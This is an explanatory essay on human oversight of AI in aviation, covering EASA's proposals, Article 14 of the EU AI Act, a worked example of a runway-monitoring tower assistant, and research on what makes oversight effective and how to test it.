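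EASA told Halldale that explanations and human-centred design should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely when necessary. The proposal also includes protections that do not depend on an operator. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. Safety-related AI could not keep learning in service, so its behaviour would not gradually drift from what operators learned in training. Updates could still change its behaviour, but only through a controlled and documented process.

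EASA would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be. This could be a stronger protection than oversight, because it keeps AI out of jobs where a missed error would be disastrous. But it works only if those who rate how critical a function is do not assume that an operator will catch the error, as Boeing assumed when it rated MCAS.

A second proposal will apply these general specifications to particular areas such as flight operations and air traffic control. EASA had planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by 10 September, when AVweb reported that EASA had not yet issued its responses to public comments on the first proposal.

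### What EASA expects of an explanation

According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), EASA distinguishes three kinds of explanation by who needs them. Developers need explanations while they build the system, end users need them during operation, and the organisations that govern and maintain it need them afterwards. Only explanations given during operation can help an operator intervene in time.

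The proposal builds on the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, from 2024, according to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents on simulated UK air traffic, applies several points from EASA's guidance:

- The explanation should include information such as the system's goals.
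- Its level of detail should suit the reader's expertise and the time available.
- It should be valid.
- The system's logs should be easy to retrieve and contain what someone would need to identify a deviation.

In the framework's solution, an air traffic agent shows its plans on imitation flight strips, the slips on which controllers note each aircraft's assigned altitude and their plan for it. A controller can read the strips at a glance, so they are probably more useful than a longer account of the agent's calculations.

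Even a valid explanation can omit what the system failed to detect, so an operator also needs to know what the system may be unable to detect in current conditions.

### When the user is remote or absent

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds two techniques, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (systems that work with explicit rules), and extends the guidance to Level 3. In Level 3 operations, the end user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). The paper is non-binding guidance that may feed into later rules.

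Most of the abilities Article 14 lists are of no use if nobody is there to exercise them, and sub-level 3B rules out an override altogether. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow this. If so, safety depends less on the operator and more on the technical safeguards and on whoever decides to put the system into service. EASA's conference paper raises the question of who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation.

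Remote oversight raises the same problems that Waymo's remote helpers had, since they saw only the cars whose requests reached them. A rule for remote oversight would need to cover how many systems one person handles, how long a request may wait, and what each system does while it waits.

Pilots' organisations oppose giving AI this much authority. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. In a joint position paper with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA (2025), it says that AI must support pilots, not replace them. The pilots' argument about responsibility is sound, even though they have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs. As African Pilot (2026) summarises the argument, people held responsible for an outcome need a matching degree of control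 over the system and understanding of it.

### A tower assistant that misses a truck

Suppose a company sells airports a control tower assistant that combines camera images with signals from vehicles' transponders and shows the runway as "clear" or "occupied". The controller decides whether an aircraft may land, so this is a Level 1 system. A maintenance truck with a faulty transponder drives onto the runway. Rain has blurred the cameras, and the screen still shows "clear".

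An aircraft is 5 kilometres from the runway, approaching at 140 knots, or about 72 metres a second. It will arrive in

5,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 69 seconds

If the pilots need at least 15 seconds' notice to abandon the landing, the controller has about 54 seconds to notice the truck and warn them. That is a long time for someone looking at the runway, but the green label on the screen gives the controller a reason to look elsewhere.

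Article 14's abilities translate into quite specific demands on the makers.

| Ability | What the makers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | Controllers know that rain weakens the cameras, and the screen tells them when this is happening |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Controllers know that they may stop checking the runway after months of correct labels |
| Interpret the output | Controllers take "clear" to mean that the system has detected no vehicle, which is a weaker claim than an empty runway |
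| Override | Controllers can send the aircraft around at once, without first correcting the assistant |
| Stop | Controllers can switch the assistant off and handle the traffic without it, at a slower rate if necessary |

The second row shows how little clause (b) guarantees, since a controller can meet it and still not look up.

Under EASA's approach, the makers would also have to define the conditions in which the assistant works, including how much rain it can handle, and supply test evidence from normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. They would need to show how the system detects a drop in its performance, and include this failure in the safety assessment. EASA also expects a workable plan for alerts, training and recovery. The air traffic service, as the deployer, would need to make sure its controllers still practise without the assistant.

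The most useful explanation here would be a short one, such as "Rain on cameras: check runway", which could be shown before the truck appeared. An explanation of why the software had labelled the runway "clear" would take longer to read and would not mention the truck.

If the assistant also issued landing clearances by itself, it would be Level 2, and the controller would have to notice when it gave one wrongly. This would be even harder in a remote tower, where controllers watch the runway through cameras. If the assistant used the same cameras, rain would impair both the assistant and the controller. The makers would then need an independent sensor, such as ground radar, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

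### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that people may be unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight could then mainly legitimise flawed systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues discuss this concern in detail in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

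Adding a human reviewer can make an AI system look acceptable even when it makes too many serious errors to run by itself. If an organisation then puts the system into use and the reviewer misses most of the errors, the public gets a system that nobody would have accepted without a reviewer, along with a person to blame for its mistakes. The original MCAS was not AI, but it was approved in much the same way.

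Green would make the institution responsible, requiring it to justify using the AI and to supply evidence that people can oversee the AI before relying on them to do so. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the justification would then go to democratic review. Democratic review makes more sense for a welfare algorithm than for a runway display, but requiring evidence beforehand suits both.

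This objection applies less to Article 14 than to a rule that only requires a person to be present, because Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A strict regulator could therefore refuse a system that nobody can oversee, while a lenient one could accept a trained employee and a stop button. How far the objection applies depends largely on how regulators and standards define "effectively".

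### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues try to define the term. On their account, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and a person can do that only under four conditions:

- *Causal power:* the person can change what the system does or the effects it has. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
- *Epistemic access:* the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
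- *Self-control:* the person can decide on that action and carry it out. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders can take this away.
- *Fitting intentions:* the person wants to reduce the risk.

The conditions distinguish failures that look alike. The Lion Air captain had causal power, because the cutout switches would have stopped MCAS, but he lacked epistemic access because nobody had told him MCAS existed. The operator in Tempe had working controls and a view of the road but did not pay enough attention. Her choice to stream a show and the monotony of the job may both have contributed.

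Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. They equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is awkward for companies, because an operator who lacked the necessary information was neither an effective safeguard nor a proper person to blame.

One reply to Green is that the conditions help a regulator spot oversight that cannot work. But people can still fail when the conditions appear to hold, because "sufficient" power and "suitable" access have no numerical thresholds, and reliable automation can erode attention after a system is approved.

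Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that good design can help. In one method, software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the software proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This improved the combined accuracy of person and software on certain tasks. The method saves people's attention for doubtful cases, but nobody checks the software when it is confident and wrong. A person restricted to the listed answers also can't correct the software when the right one is missing.

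Oversight can also happen away from the operator's desk. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Someone reviewing a month of tower recordings could discover that the assistant misses vehicles in rain, even if each controller had seen the problem only once. Such a review comes close to the institutional responsibility Green wants, but it helps only with future incidents, so someone in the tower still has to notice when the assistant misses a vehicle.

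### Designing for intervention

A person with good information still needs a quick way to act on it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that designers should plan for intervention from the start. He defines an intervention as a temporary change to what the automation does, after which it resumes. A suitable interface would let people observe the relevant part of the process, show or suggest what they can do, and let them easily start, end and sometimes undo the intervention.

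Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If it is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel for a moment or make the car turn back earlier this time. These last two options take more mental effort than a pause, but none of the three requires switching the automation off for good. He thinks the driver also needs to know whether the car missed the soil because its camera is dirty or because it was never built to recognise such soil, since that affects which intervention will work.

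In the tower, the controller could mark the runway as occupied until the truck had left. The assistant would keep tracking everything else, and its display would no longer contradict what the controller could see. This is clearly better than a stop button, which would remove all of the assistant's help because of one error.

Automatic resumption is also risky because users may not notice it. Herrmann requires that users can clearly tell when the automation has taken over again, whereas MCAS restarted without any message to the pilots. For a runway, it would be safer to keep the "occupied" mark until the controller removes it or a separate sensor confirms that the truck has gone.

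Herrmann bases his proposal on existing literature and worked examples. He wants people to monitor AI only at particular times or on particular occasions, since constant checking would defeat the purpose of using it. That makes sense if people get a cue to check, but a silent failure gives none, and better controls will not help a controller who wrongly believes the runway is clear.

### What would count as evidence

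Article 14 sets no limits on the rate of missed errors or on response time, and it does not require a trial with the people who will oversee the system. Another part of the Act requires providers to test against metrics fixed in advance, but lets them choose metrics that suit the system's purpose. A provider could therefore test its software thoroughly and still learn little about how well people catch its mistakes. Joint testing of people and AI is meant to address this weakness.

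The amount of evidence needed can be large. Suppose the tower assistant's makers want to show, with 95% confidence, that controllers overlook fewer than one in 100 of its misses. If the controllers catch every miss in n independent trials, n has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 299 trials. With 12 controllers, that means about 25 failures each, and people who see so many failures learn to expect them. A more realistic test would give each controller a single unannounced failure after a long period of correct labels. With 29 controllers, a perfect result would show only that they overlook fewer than one in 10.

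The AI Act and EASA leave most of the details to technical documents. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. EASA plans to issue guidance and "acceptable means of compliance", which describe ways to satisfy its rules. These documents could specify how many operators to test, whether the failures must be unexpected, and what miss rate is tolerable for a given danger. SAIG cites research by the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, which found that Article 14's flexibility makes it hard to apply and that deployers need concrete examples and criteria.

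EASA already suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". For the tower assistant, even a small trial with an unannounced truck would give better evidence on this than a statement that controllers will remain vigilant.
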